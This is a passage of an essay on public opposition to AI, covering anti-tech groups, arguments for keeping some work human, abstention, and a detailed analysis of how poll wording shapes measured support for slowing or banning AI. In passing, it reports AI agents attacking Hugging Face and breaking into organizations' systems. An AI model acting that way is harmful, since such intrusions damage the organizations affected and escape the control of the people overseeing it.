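- Criminals and terrorists can exploit it, and it threatens jobs.
- Governments already use it for surveillance and repression.
- It consumes huge amounts of energy while the authorities ask the public to save energy.
- It adds to pollution, including the waste water from French chip factories.

The group also complains that nobody consulted the public. A supporter of regulation could agree with all of these complaints. French ownership of data centers would address the one about American companies, and cleaner factories would reduce the pollution. The group rejects AI altogether because it believes nobody can reform the system that produces it.

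That belief is too strong, because competition doesn't always punish restraint. In the Leuven model of an AI race, two states that are afraid enough of losing control do best by pausing together. Governments have also agreed to give up profitable technologies, such as the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. The argument also counts against Kaczynski's own remedy, because a country that dismantled its industry would be at the mercy of one that kept it. The system would have to collapse almost everywhere, and Anti-Tech Resistance hopes for a cascading failure. A great many of the billions of people who depend on industrial farming, medicine and water treatment would die in such a collapse.

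Few critics of AI want anything like this. McQuillan says he supports science, and he praises the occupation of a factory where workers want to make cargo bikes and solar panels instead of truck axles. The French writer Éric Sadin organized a counter-summit during the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and, in a piece for Green Left, mocked the promise that regulation would prevent AI's worst excesses. Anti-Tech Resistance still disrupted his event because the planned speakers included the mayor of Paris, Anne Hidalgo, whom the group accused of being pro-AI.

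### Work that should remain human

Some things are valuable partly because a person did them. An AI might write a better eulogy than a widow can, but the mourners came to hear from her. People who think this way can admit that AI does the job well and still object to using it, which makes theirs the clearest case of opposition that doesn't depend on AI's consequences.

The film director Guillermo del Toro told the American broadcaster NPR in October 2025 that he would rather die than use generative AI. An anonymous website, *The FAQ of Artificial Intelligence*, gives reasons why someone might reject AI but not other machines. One is that earlier automation mostly replaced physical or routine work, whereas AI replaces people in creative tasks. Another is that AI makes people rely less on one another, because asking a machine is easier than asking a friend.

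McQuillan, a teacher, argues that generative AI undermines teaching and the possibility of critical thought. He also told Hendrix that universities had already nearly given up on real learning as they became large, finance-driven institutions, and that AI was only the "final straw". If he is right, banning chatbots would not be enough to restore real learning.

The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, an Orthodox Christian, rejects AI on religious grounds. According to the podcast *Why Is Everyone Talking About “Against the Machine”?*, his 2025 book *Against the Machine* brought him profiles in the *New York Times*, the *New Yorker* and *The Atlantic*. Kingsnorth argues that technological society has cut people off from their past, their place, their community and prayer. On this view, AI is a spiritual problem, and better-behaved AI could make the problem worse because it would be harder to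 give up. But religious belief does not have to lead to rejection. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, for example, supports medical AI.

The belief that some work should remain human is much more persuasive for some uses of AI than for others. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, nearly all participants called a romance with a robot unnatural, but few said the same of an AI that draws up the staff rota. A person who wants to reject all AI on these grounds has to argue that accepting uses like the rota leads to accepting uses like the robot romance, or that relying on machines for small tasks gradually weakens people's ability to do larger ones.

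### Refusing AI without wanting a ban

Delton's *What Now, Humanist?*, a review essay on two books about technology companies, opens with a 1964 speech by the student activist Mario Savio. Savio described a machine so odious that "you can't even passively take part" and then told his listeners to make it stop. A person can refuse to take part without trying to stop the machine.

King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of the British adults surveyed deliberately limit how much AI they use. The most common reason was concern about data privacy, security and compliance (29%), followed by a preference for existing ways of working (22%). The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults in June 2026 for King's College London and Responsible AI UK, a research program.

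These figures are poor evidence of rejection. Someone who limits their use of AI may still use it every day, and some people who limit it feel positive about it. Stronger data protection might satisfy those who worry about privacy. The preference for existing ways of working is closer to the belief that certain work should remain human, but it could also be habit. Generation Z use AI more regularly than millennials and baby boomers and are also more likely to limit their use, which suggests that experience with AI can make people more selective about it. Kate Devlin, one of the researchers, says many people hold positive and negative opinions of AI at once.

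In the survey, 70 percent of respondents also think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. A person can delete a chatbot but can't easily find out whether an employer or a bank uses AI to assess them. Devlin wants people to be able to choose when AI is applied to them and to opt out where it matters, which would protect those who abstain without taking AI away from anyone else.

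The limited evidence on prohibition suggests that the public leans against it. ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI, But Worried About Jobs* (2024) describes an earlier British survey on several AI policies, in which a ban on new AI research was the only policy that more adults opposed than supported. Opinion has become slightly more negative since then, and people who oppose a research ban might still want to prohibit some products. But these surveys provide no evidence that the many people who limit their own use of AI want it outlawed.

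Organizations that sound as if they reject AI may not want to abolish it. French civil society groups formed the Hiatus coalition before the Paris summit "to resist AI and its world". Its manifesto, in La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), opposes the "massive and widespread deployment" of AI. A supporter could agree with that and still tolerate a hospital's diagnostic program.

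### Is AI too broad to reject?

Spam filters, chatbots and programs that predict the shape of proteins have little in common from a user's point of view, so rejecting all of them may seem as odd as rejecting chemistry. In *Let's Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech*, Doctorow (2018) similarly found it hard to imagine how anyone could realistically be "anti-tech", since the future will contain more technology in any case. Some people do hold this view, such as the members of Anti-Tech Resistance, though it is harder to live by.

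McQuillan answered the objection by telling Hendrix that by AI he means systems built on neural networks, from the models behind chatbots to those that predict protein folding, and that his critique applies to all of them. This definition makes it fairly clear what he rejects, but it does not fit his reasons very well. Predicting how a protein folds does not deny anyone their right to an explanation or wrongly refuse them a benefit, and some of the case studies in his book concern older algorithms that don't use machine learning. The harm he describes seems to come from sorting people by computer, whether or not the system uses a neural network.

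The different kinds of AI share an industry. The same companies, chips and data centers can serve a welfare office and a biology laboratory. People who object to that industry's power or energy use have a reason to treat AI as one thing, although their objection would mostly not apply to a small model running on a laptop.

### The benefits that rejection would give up

Hendrix raised protein folding with McQuillan as an example of what people would lose without AI. McQuillan accepted that AI "does real things" but left open what they are worth. He spent most of his answer attacking politicians who try to balance AI's benefits against its risks, a habit of compromise he blames for the rise of the far right. Even if he is right about the politicians, his reply does not address the loss to patients who need drugs that AI could help discover.

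He also doubted that there was much to lose, since in 2025 he found the idea that language models could improve anybody's work "pretty dumb." That argument was weak then and is weaker now that models match professionals in mathematics and programming. The case against AI doesn't depend on it. The *Anti-AI Manifesto* (2026), a letter to the socialist magazine *Cosmonaut*, concedes that nobody can seriously believe AI is useless.

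In *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, Molnar (2026) responds to Marc Andreessen's claim that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. She replies that the industry's pursuit of scale above all else is not inevitable. This is a good answer to people who say that resistance is futile, but it does not address Andreessen's claim. A more direct answer would be that the money now going into data centers could save more lives if governments spent it on clinics and ordinary medical research. That may be true of some of the money, but investors who gave up on AI would not necessarily fund clinics instead, and some discoveries might come much later without AI.

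This objection is weaker against people who refuse AI only in their own work. Del Toro's decision to make films without it doesn't harm any patients. A doctor's refusal to use a more accurate diagnostic program is harder to defend, because the patients bear the risk. Reserving care work for humans similarly harms people who need care wherever there are too few carers.

### Does abstaining change anything?

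The Cosmonaut letter, which opposes AI, argues that protest has achieved very little so far. It says that expressions of disgust, artworks and a papal encyclical have changed nothing, except perhaps by halting the construction of some data centers. One person's refusal to use a chatbot matters even less to a company with hundreds of millions of customers.

The newsletter *Ten Reasons to Resist AI* replies that AI companies are more vulnerable than they look. They are spending enormous sums on data centers years before their products become profitable, and those investments could fail if people stop adopting AI. For this to work, a great many customers would have to leave, including employers and governments. The British figures are not encouraging, since most people still feel unable to avoid AI even though 42% already limit their use.

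Refusal can also work through social norms. A speaker in the Harvard Gazette (2026) cites the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that norms, markets and the design of a technology regulate behavior, as law does. If readers thought less of novelists who used AI, publishers would have a reason to avoid AI-written books without any ban. Norms also help with the problem Polak describes, because abstaining disadvantages a person most when few others do it, and each additional abstainer makes refusal a little easier for the next. McQuillan's councils would serve the same purpose, because a workforce that refuses a new AI tool together is harder to punish than one employee.

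A fashion for rejecting AI is easy to mistake for a social norm against it. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* reported that about a hundred people in pointy gnome hats marched through Lower Manhattan over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026, chanting against AI and urging onlookers to put their phones away. In *The arrogance of the tech-skeptics*, Dee (2026) wonders whether the whole anti-tech project is itself a product. A company could sell AI-free notebooks and retreats to people like the marchers without making AI any less common.

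Some people who abstain from using AI do not expect to change anything. A man who writes a condolence letter himself because he thinks a grieving friend deserves his own words has achieved his aim once he mails it.

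## How survey wording changes the size of each group

In September 2026, 48% of Americans favored pausing work on more advanced AI models, 55% thought slowing AI down would be a good thing, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and 73% put safe development ahead of keeping a lead over other countries. Politico, Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC collected these answers within a few weeks of each other, so changes in opinion probably explain little of the spread. Most of it seems to come from differences in the questions' subjects, answer options and stated trade-offs.

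### Questions about pace

Four American pollsters asked directly about speed in 2026. Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in January about the use of AI in the United States. Pew Research Center asked in February, for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), whether AI "is advancing" too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. YouGov asked twice for *The Economist*, three weeks apart and in slightly different words. AP-NORC asked in September about AI's development.

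| Survey | Subject | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | The use of AI "moving too quickly" | 1,005 registered voters | 60% | about 30% | 6% | about 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 17–23 | AI "advancing too quickly" | 5,119 adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI's advancement "moving too fast" | Adults | 71% | in remainder | 2% | 27% |
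| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI "advancing too quickly" | Adults | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | AI developing "too fast" | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The British figure is similar, at 65% in the UK AI Compass survey of December 2025. When surveys offer that answer, about six in ten adults or slightly more say that AI is moving too fast.

People who say AI is moving too fast may not all mean the same thing. A parent may think schools are bringing in chatbots too quickly and have no opinion on how fast laboratories train new models. The Fox question about "use" covers that objection, but a question about development may not. Respondents also differ in what they think of as AI. When Gottfried and colleagues asked for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% named AI agents, although the survey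 took place in February, before agents attacked Hugging Face. Many people who say AI is moving too fast are probably not thinking about frontier research, so their answer is weak evidence that they would support limits on it.

Small wording changes may matter as well. YouGov's figure fell from 71% to 65% in three weeks, while the phrase changed from "moving too fast" to "advancing too quickly". Six points is more than sampling error usually produces between two polls of a thousand or more people. But the polls also had different dates, and perhaps different preceding questions, so the wording is only one possible cause. A reader who saw only the two figures might think concern about AI was fading.

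News reports sometimes treat the view that AI is developing too fast as a call to slow it down. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 think the technology "should be slowed", but AP-NORC had asked only whether it was developing too fast. Someone can think it is and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they believe China would not slow down too. The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which ended on September 20, did ask about slowing down. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% of the poll's 1,277 respondents called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing. The other 32% were unsure or did not answer, which suggests that people find it easier to judge the speed of AI than to say what should happen next.

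### What "not sure" does to the numbers

Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. If an analyst leaves them out, the share who think AI is advancing too quickly becomes

63 ÷ (63 + 19 + 2) = 63 ÷ 84 = 75%.

Of all adults, 63% say AI is advancing too quickly, compared with 75% of those who gave an opinion. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) uses the share of all adults, rounded up slightly in the title.

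AP-NORC very probably did not offer "not sure" as an answer. Its three answers add up to 99%, which leaves hardly anyone without an opinion. This also fits how it polls on other subjects. AP-NORC's *May 2026 Topline* (2026) shows that when people don't know whether they approve of President Trump, or skip the question, it asks which way they lean, and almost nobody is then left without an answer.

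AP-NORC's 64% and Pew's 63% move further apart when people who gave no opinion are excluded. Among those who gave one, the share who think AI is moving too fast is 75% in Pew's survey and 74% in YouGov's later poll, where many people were unsure, but 65% in AP-NORC's and about 63% in Fox's, where few were.

This would make sense if people who are unsure mostly do not think AI is too fast. Suppose that a fraction *f* of Pew's unsure respondents would have chosen "too quickly" if they had been unable to say "not sure". The total would then have been

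63 + 16*f* percent.

Leaving out the unsure people amounts to assuming that *f* is 0.75, meaning they would have divided as everyone else did. AP-NORC's 64% corresponds to an *f* of only about 0.06. In that case nearly all the unsure people would have chosen the other answers, and "about right" is an easy one for someone who has no view. This would also explain why AP-NORC found more people than Pew who said "about right" (27% against 19%) and "too slow" (8% against 2%).

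The calculation assumes that opinion did not change between February and September, which is doubtful because AI agents broke into several organizations' systems that summer. If concern grew by more than a percentage point, even an *f* of zero could not reconcile the two surveys, and some other difference in wording or sampling must have lowered AP-NORC's figure. A pollster could measure the effect of a "not sure" option by offering it to a random half of one sample.

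Unsure respondents also differ from the rest. On another Pew question, about AI's effect on society, 50% of people who had heard nothing about AI were unsure, compared with 8% of those who had heard a lot. The share was 21% among people aged 65 and over and 8% among those under 30. If the same pattern holds for questions about pace, leaving out unsure respondents gives extra weight to younger people and those who have heard more about AI. Comparing AP-NORC's 64% with either Pew's 75% or the 63% does not show whether concern fell or stayed the same.

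### Choosing between two statements

Forced-choice questions, which make respondents pick one of two opposed statements, have produced some of the largest majorities for caution. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports one such question from the Axios Harris 100 poll, and Fox News asked another in December 2025. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), compiled by an American advocacy group, describes an earlier example from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favors a cautious approach. The Reuters/Ipsos poll also included a forced-choice question.

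| Survey | Cautious statement | Fast statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July 2024 | A careful, controlled approach that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving forward as fast as possible | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs | Develop AI quickly to speed breakthroughs, even at the price of mistakes | 77% to 23% |
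| Fox, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the United States | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

The Axios Harris question pairs going slowly with getting things right, and going quickly with making mistakes. Neither statement fits someone who thinks companies learn by releasing products quickly and fixing them. The question mentions a drawback of each pace, which a simple question about pace does not, but its wording presupposes that going slowly works.

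The careful approach in the Fox question need not be slow, so a voter who is happy with the present speed but wants companies to test their models can choose it. The rapid approach is presented with one reason, competition with China, so it may lose voters who want speed for new medicines and gain others who care mainly about China. AIPI's cautious statement includes the goal of keeping weapons away from terrorists, which few people of any opinion would reject.

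The Reuters/Ipsos question does not mention speed, but the same respondents also said whether slowing down would be good. At least 18% of them (73 − 55) put safety first without calling a slowdown a good thing. They may want regulation at the present speed, or they may not have decided.

Forced choices also remove the middle position. Two Fox polls, taken about six weeks apart with similar samples, give a rough idea of where the people in the middle go. In December, when voters had to choose between a careful and a rapid approach, 20% chose the rapid one. In January, 60% said that the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% too slowly, while 34% were content or had no opinion. If everyone in the "too quickly" group had chosen the careful approach in December, and everyone in the "too slowly" group the rapid one, the 34% must have divided into about 20 points for care and 14 for speed. Real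 voters will not have been so consistent, but a split like this could explain how the same public showed 6% support for a faster pace in one poll and 20% in the other.

Forced-choice questions exaggerate both the demand for a slowdown and the demand for speed. They are more useful for finding out what people would give up. In the Axios Harris poll, 77% chose slow development even though they were told it would delay breakthroughs. This is better evidence of commitment than an answer to a question that mentions no drawback to going slowly.

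### Pausing and banning

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey measures support for slowing AI and support for banning it separately, with a three-question scale for each. Averaging several questions makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed the answers of a nationally representative American sample from 2023. They call slowing a "soft" measure, meaning one that limits some applications or slows development without direct enforcement, and call immediate bans or broad prohibitions "strong" measures. They found broad support for regulating AI.

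Americans in this survey who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it and to support bans. So were those who had more trust in the government, while people who trusted AI companies or AI systems tended to support restrictions less. The result for trust in the government is a little surprising, because someone who expects officials to regulate badly might prefer an outright ban, which leaves officials less to decide. Since the data come from one point in time, they can't show that losing trust in the government would change anyone's mind about a ban.

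The division into soft and strong measures does not fit the proposals of 2026 very well. Amodei's compulsory waiting period would slow AI development by law, so it is neither a ban nor an unenforced measure. A ban on superintelligence is strong in Bullock and colleagues' sense, but it would not affect most of today's AI, while a "soft" slowdown could affect all of it.

More recent polls usually ask about a single proposal. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 48% favored pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favored continuing it, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The other 21% took neither side. The same month, the polling firm Data for Progress surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters on the bill by Sanders and Casar. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it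 and 25% opposed it.

The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so someone who wants only the pause has to accept both or reject both. Survey researchers call this a double-barreled question. The bill may also attract people who mainly want regulation, because the pause would end once safety rules existed. The 68% therefore doesn't measure support for banning superintelligence. Politico's question contrasted a pause with continued development, which may have made the drawbacks of pausing more obvious. The 20-point gap between the polls could come from any of these differences, or from the difference between likely voters and the general public.

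An older poll, which YouGov conducted for AIPI in September 2023, asked 1,118 Americans about superintelligence alone. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. Even this wording doesn't specify how long the ban would last, so it could appeal both to signatories of the 2025 statement, who would lift the ban under certain conditions, and to people who never want superintelligence.

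Pollsters have asked much less often about stopping all AI. Very few respondents wanted that in the September 2026 poll for CBS News, though the option of slowing down probably drew some people away from a complete stop, as middle options tend to do. A yes-or-no question about banning all AI would inflate support for a ban, because people who are merely angry with AI companies would have no other way to show it. More British adults opposed than supported a ban on new AI research when asked a question of roughly this kind.

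### Answers that look like rejection

Many headlines about hostility to AI rest on questions about feelings or expectations, which are weak evidence of what people want to happen. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In June 2026, 52% said that it did, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026). A woman who worries about her son using AI for homework but relies on AI translation at work could be more concerned than excited without wanting either use to stop.

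The share of people who say AI is bad for society depends on the answers a survey offers. In October 2026, an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults found that 57% thought AI bad for society and 42% thought it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These answers leave almost no room for a middle position. Pew's February survey offered one, and 31% expected AI's effect on society over the next 20 years to be equally positive and negative, while 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive. The questions differ in other ways, including the period they cover, but the chance to say "both" probably accounts for much of the gap.

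Most of the 57% do not seem to hold an extreme view. Only 17% of respondents called AI extremely bad for society, and 50% said AI was good for them personally. A person can also think AI is bad for society because the law is weak or a few companies control it, and better laws or more competition would change that view.

"Too fast" is also a poor measure of rejection, because it is about AI's pace rather than whether AI should exist. People who reject AI will usually choose it because it is the most critical answer available, but many people who like AI will choose it too. In the YouGov poll in which 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, 65% also agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine, so at least 30% of respondents must have given both answers.

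The share of people who fear extinction from AI also varies greatly with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 33% saw a high risk of extinction from the growth of AI. When YouGov asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. The share falls as the question moves from worry to probability and then to certainty. Even the 22% who agreed could consistently want to ban superintelligence without opposing other AI.

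A question can come closer to measuring rejection of AI as such by removing a common objection in advance. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people to suppose that AI had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. 3% would want to rely on AI alone, 81% would want both, and 14% would want only a human. Some of the 14% may not have believed the premise, but those who did are refusing AI for a reason other than its accuracy, at least for their own scans. They might not object to AI in a warehouse.

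### Party and age

The distance between Democrats and Republicans depends heavily on the question.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a careful, controlled approach (AIPI, July 2024) | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May 29–June 1, 2026) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Support the Sanders and Casar bill (Data for Progress, September 2026) | 72% | 63% | 9 |
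| AI is bad for society (ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026) | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% | 22 |

The two questions about pace produced the most surprising results, with a gap of 5 points around the end of May and 22 in September. Trump publicly opposed a slowdown between those dates, and some Republicans may have followed him. Others may take "too fast" as a criticism of his policy. The ABC poll gives some support to this, since 80% of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI but only 49% of other Republicans did. Loyalty to Trump can't be the whole explanation, because a clear majority of Republicans backed a bill that would go much further than a slowdown in the same month as the AP-NORC poll.

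Independents are another example of how "not sure" answers can mislead. In YouGov's poll, 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly, a smaller share than among Democrats or Republicans. But about a fifth of independents chose neither "too quickly" nor "about the right pace", compared with fewer than a tenth of Democrats and Republicans. Among people who chose one of those two answers, 78% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 70% of Republicans said "too quickly", which puts independents much closer to Democrats.

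Age has no consistent relationship with views on pace. In AP-NORC's poll, 70% of people under 30 said too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 61% and 65% of every age group said so. In December, Fox found that young voters were more likely to want a careful approach, but in January it found that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. One possible reason for the difference is that older voters dislike encountering AI in daily life but also worry more about China. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slow development, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z.

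Young people are more consistently negative about what AI will do. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Pew found a similar pattern, with 48% of people under 30 expecting a negative effect on society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. Part of the Pew gap exists because older people were more often unsure. It shrinks from 13 points to about 8 when unsure respondents are excluded.

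The difference between women and men is more consistent across surveys. In the Pew survey, 68% of women and 58% of men thought AI was advancing too quickly, and women were more cautious than men in both Fox polls.

### Change since 2023

In July 2023, 72% of the 1,001 voters YouGov surveyed for AIPI already preferred to slow the development of AI, while 8% preferred to speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* presented this as a clear instruction to policymakers.

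The 72% in the 2023 AIPI poll and the 55% who called a slowdown a good thing in the September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll don't show that support has fallen, because the polls differed in wording and sample. AIPI asked voters to choose between slowing down and speeding up, while Reuters/Ipsos asked adults whether slowing down would be good or bad. People content with the present speed might have leaned toward "slow down" in 2023 because the alternative was to go faster, and said "not sure" in 2026.

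Questions that pollsters have repeated in the same form are a better guide, although they measure worry and trust, not views on pace. The share of voters who told Fox they were extremely or very worried about AI rose from 56% in 2023 to 63% in December 2025, and by 13 points among those under 30. The share who told Pew they were "more concerned than excited" went from 50% in June 2025 to 52% a year later, which could be chance. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% to 39% between August and September 2026, also within the usual margin of error. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still somewhat above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

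Americans have become more worried about AI since 2023, though not on every measure. It is harder to say whether more of them want AI development to slow down, because the 2026 polls about pace used different questions from the 2023 polls that found large majorities in favor of a slowdown.

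## Whether people who want AI slowed also reject it

People who like AI and people who reject it can both say it is developing too fast, so a question about pace alone does not show which group is larger.

If most people who say AI is developing "too fast" accept AI itself, they judge its pace separately, and good laws or convincing safety tests would change that judgment. If most have disliked AI from the start, they object to the speed because of that general dislike, and slower development would not satisfy them for long.

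Even if support for a slowdown and rejection of AI both came from a general dislike of AI, most supporters of a slowdown might still accept AI. Suppose each person's dislike of AI were scored from 0 to 10. People at 3 or above might say that AI is moving too fast, those at 6 or above might also object to AI companions, and only those at 9 or above would want all AI banned. Everyone who wanted the ban would then also say "too fast", but they could be a minority of the people who said it.

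### Six groups of British adults

The UK AI Compass survey shows that people who say AI is developing "too fast" are a varied group. Two research firms, Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, designed the survey and reported it in *What the UK public thinks about AI*. YouGov questioned 2,911 adults between November 27 and December 19, 2025. The weighted results exclude people who would not give their ethnicity or education, leaving 2,774.

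The researchers then used latent class analysis, which sorts respondents into groups with similar answers. The method assumes that the public contains several hidden types of people, each with its own typical answers. People of one type might have a 90% chance of saying "too fast" and a 95% chance of being concerned, while for another type the chances might be 40% and 30%. A computer adjusts the sizes of the types and these probabilities until they reproduce the real answers as closely as possible. The researchers choose the number of types by balancing fit to the answers against simplicity. They settled on six, partly because six groups were easy to interpret, so another team might reasonably have chosen five or seven.

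| Group | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned | View of AI's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16.3% | 81% | 27% | 54% say about right |
| Hopeful Regulators | 12.8% | 83% | 46% | Lean toward too fast |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16.3% | 82% | 81% | 75% say too fast |
| Uncertain Middle | 11.1% | 44% | 62% | Lean toward too fast |
| Alarmed Populists | 19.5% | 52% | 97% | 89% say too fast |
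| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24.1% | 31% | 83% | Lean toward too fast |

Pragmatic Sceptics and Alarmed Populists both want AI to slow down, but they differ in background and in their attitudes to AI. The Sceptics are the best educated of the six groups, and most of them have used AI. Alarmed Populists are older and mostly women, and fewer than 1% of them are excited about AI. In focus groups held in April 2026, Deepak, a senior engineer, described AI as "statistical pattern matching" and said the word "intelligence" was marketing. Rashid, a retired man from the Midlands, compared it to "a God that could destroy our whole society." An audit might reassure Deepak but seems very unlikely to satisfy Rashid.

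At least 94% of Alarmed Populists want stronger laws to make AI safe. This suggests that they could accept some forms of AI, though some may want laws only because they see no chance of a ban. The researchers warn that the group could move from "regulate it" to "ban it" if protection never arrives. This is a forecast, not a survey result, but it raises the possibility that a conditional objection to AI can become unconditional.

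Many people outside these two groups also think AI is moving too fast. The two groups together account for only about 30 of the 65 percentage points. Market Optimists can add at most 7 or 8, because 54% of them think the pace is about right. The rest must come from the other three groups, so at least 58% of the people in those groups combined say "too fast". One of the three is the Hopeful Regulators, 42% of whom are excited about AI.

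The segmentation can't show that opposition to pace is a separate judgment, because the researchers used answers about pace to form the groups, along with concern, excitement, trust and beliefs about who will benefit. Researchers who look for people who are both worried and unhappy with the pace will find some. The differences in AI use are more informative, because the researchers don't list AI use as a basis for the groups.

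They conclude from these differences that knowing about AI does not make people less worried and may worry them more. Their own figures mostly suggest otherwise. Concern averages 52% in the three groups where more than 80% have used AI, and 84% in the other three. Pragmatic Sceptics are an exception, but people with experience of AI seem on the whole to be less concerned, either because experience reassures them or because worried people avoid using it.

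### Users who say "too fast"

Some people must both use AI and think it is moving too fast. In the British survey, 60% had used an AI tool and 65% said the pace was too fast. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so the smallest possible overlap is

60 + 65 − 100 = 25%.

At least 25% of adults have used AI and also say it is developing "too fast", since 65% say "too fast" and only 40% have never used AI. This means at least 38% of the people who say "too fast" (25 ÷ 65) have used AI. The overlap can't exceed 60% of adults, the share who have used AI, and it would be 39% (0.60 × 0.65) if using AI had no connection with views on pace. The true figure is probably somewhat below 39%, because concern is lower in the groups that use AI most. Among Pragmatic Sceptics, at least 57% have both used AI and called it too fast.

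Having tried AI is weak evidence of accepting it. The survey counted anyone who had ever personally used a tool such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. That includes an office worker whose employer requires Copilot, a teacher who wanted to see what pupils were handing in, and a novelist who tried a chatbot once and hated it.

People who dislike AI may still follow its advice. Researchers at City St George's, University of London, asked more than 1,250 people whether they would prefer financial advice from a human or an AI, and most chose a human. The participants then made investment decisions with real money at stake, received advice from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser, and could revise their choices. They followed the AI's advice as much as the human's, according to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*.

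Not using AI is equally ambiguous as evidence of rejecting it. Only 31% of Disengaged Traditionalists have used AI, but the researchers describe most of the group as giving it very little thought, and someone who has never used a chatbot may just not need one.

The King's College London survey on limiting AI use also concludes that attitudes are not split between a clear "pro" and "anti", because so many people have mixed opinions. Jack Stilgoe, one of its authors, adds that even the people who use AI most are ambivalent. Views did become more negative between October 2023 and June 2026, as the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% to 52% and the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%.

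That is good evidence that the public isn't split into two opposed camps, but it isn't evidence against a general dislike of AI that varies in strength. If everyone's views fell on a single scale, most people could still be near the middle and would sound ambivalent.

The British focus groups offer a little evidence that people would accept AI under certain conditions. Linda, a grandmother whose family faces dementia care costing £3,000 a week, wondered how robots might one day help. Rory, who runs a children's mental health service in Scotland, was testing a system that could cut the wait for a first appointment from 18 weeks to 12. The researchers report that participants welcomed such uses only if AI filled gaps in public services on terms that served the public, and turned against them otherwise. The five groups had 48 members in all, too few to show how common this conditional acceptance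 is.

### Opposition as a moral conviction

The main evidence for a general dislike comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a team of psychologists including Oldemburgo de Mello and Côté. They use "moralization" to mean treating AI as a matter of right and wrong instead of weighing its drawbacks and benefits. The team first measured moral language in 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI were about as moralized as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, two technologies with long histories of moral opposition. According to another version of the paper, moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E. However, editors choose which headlines to print, and readers may not share the tone.

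The surveys that followed are better evidence about the public. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, such as AI-generated art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, depending on the use. Most opponents gave answers that Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues regard as signs of moral conviction:

- Consequence insensitivity: no benefit would change their minds.
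- Quantity insensitivity: a small amount of it is as wrong as a large amount.
- Universalism: it is wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

An earlier version of the paper reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in three of the four uses it covered: art, companionship and legal AI. Most opponents of the fourth apparently did care about them, so even firm opposition to AI is sometimes conditional.

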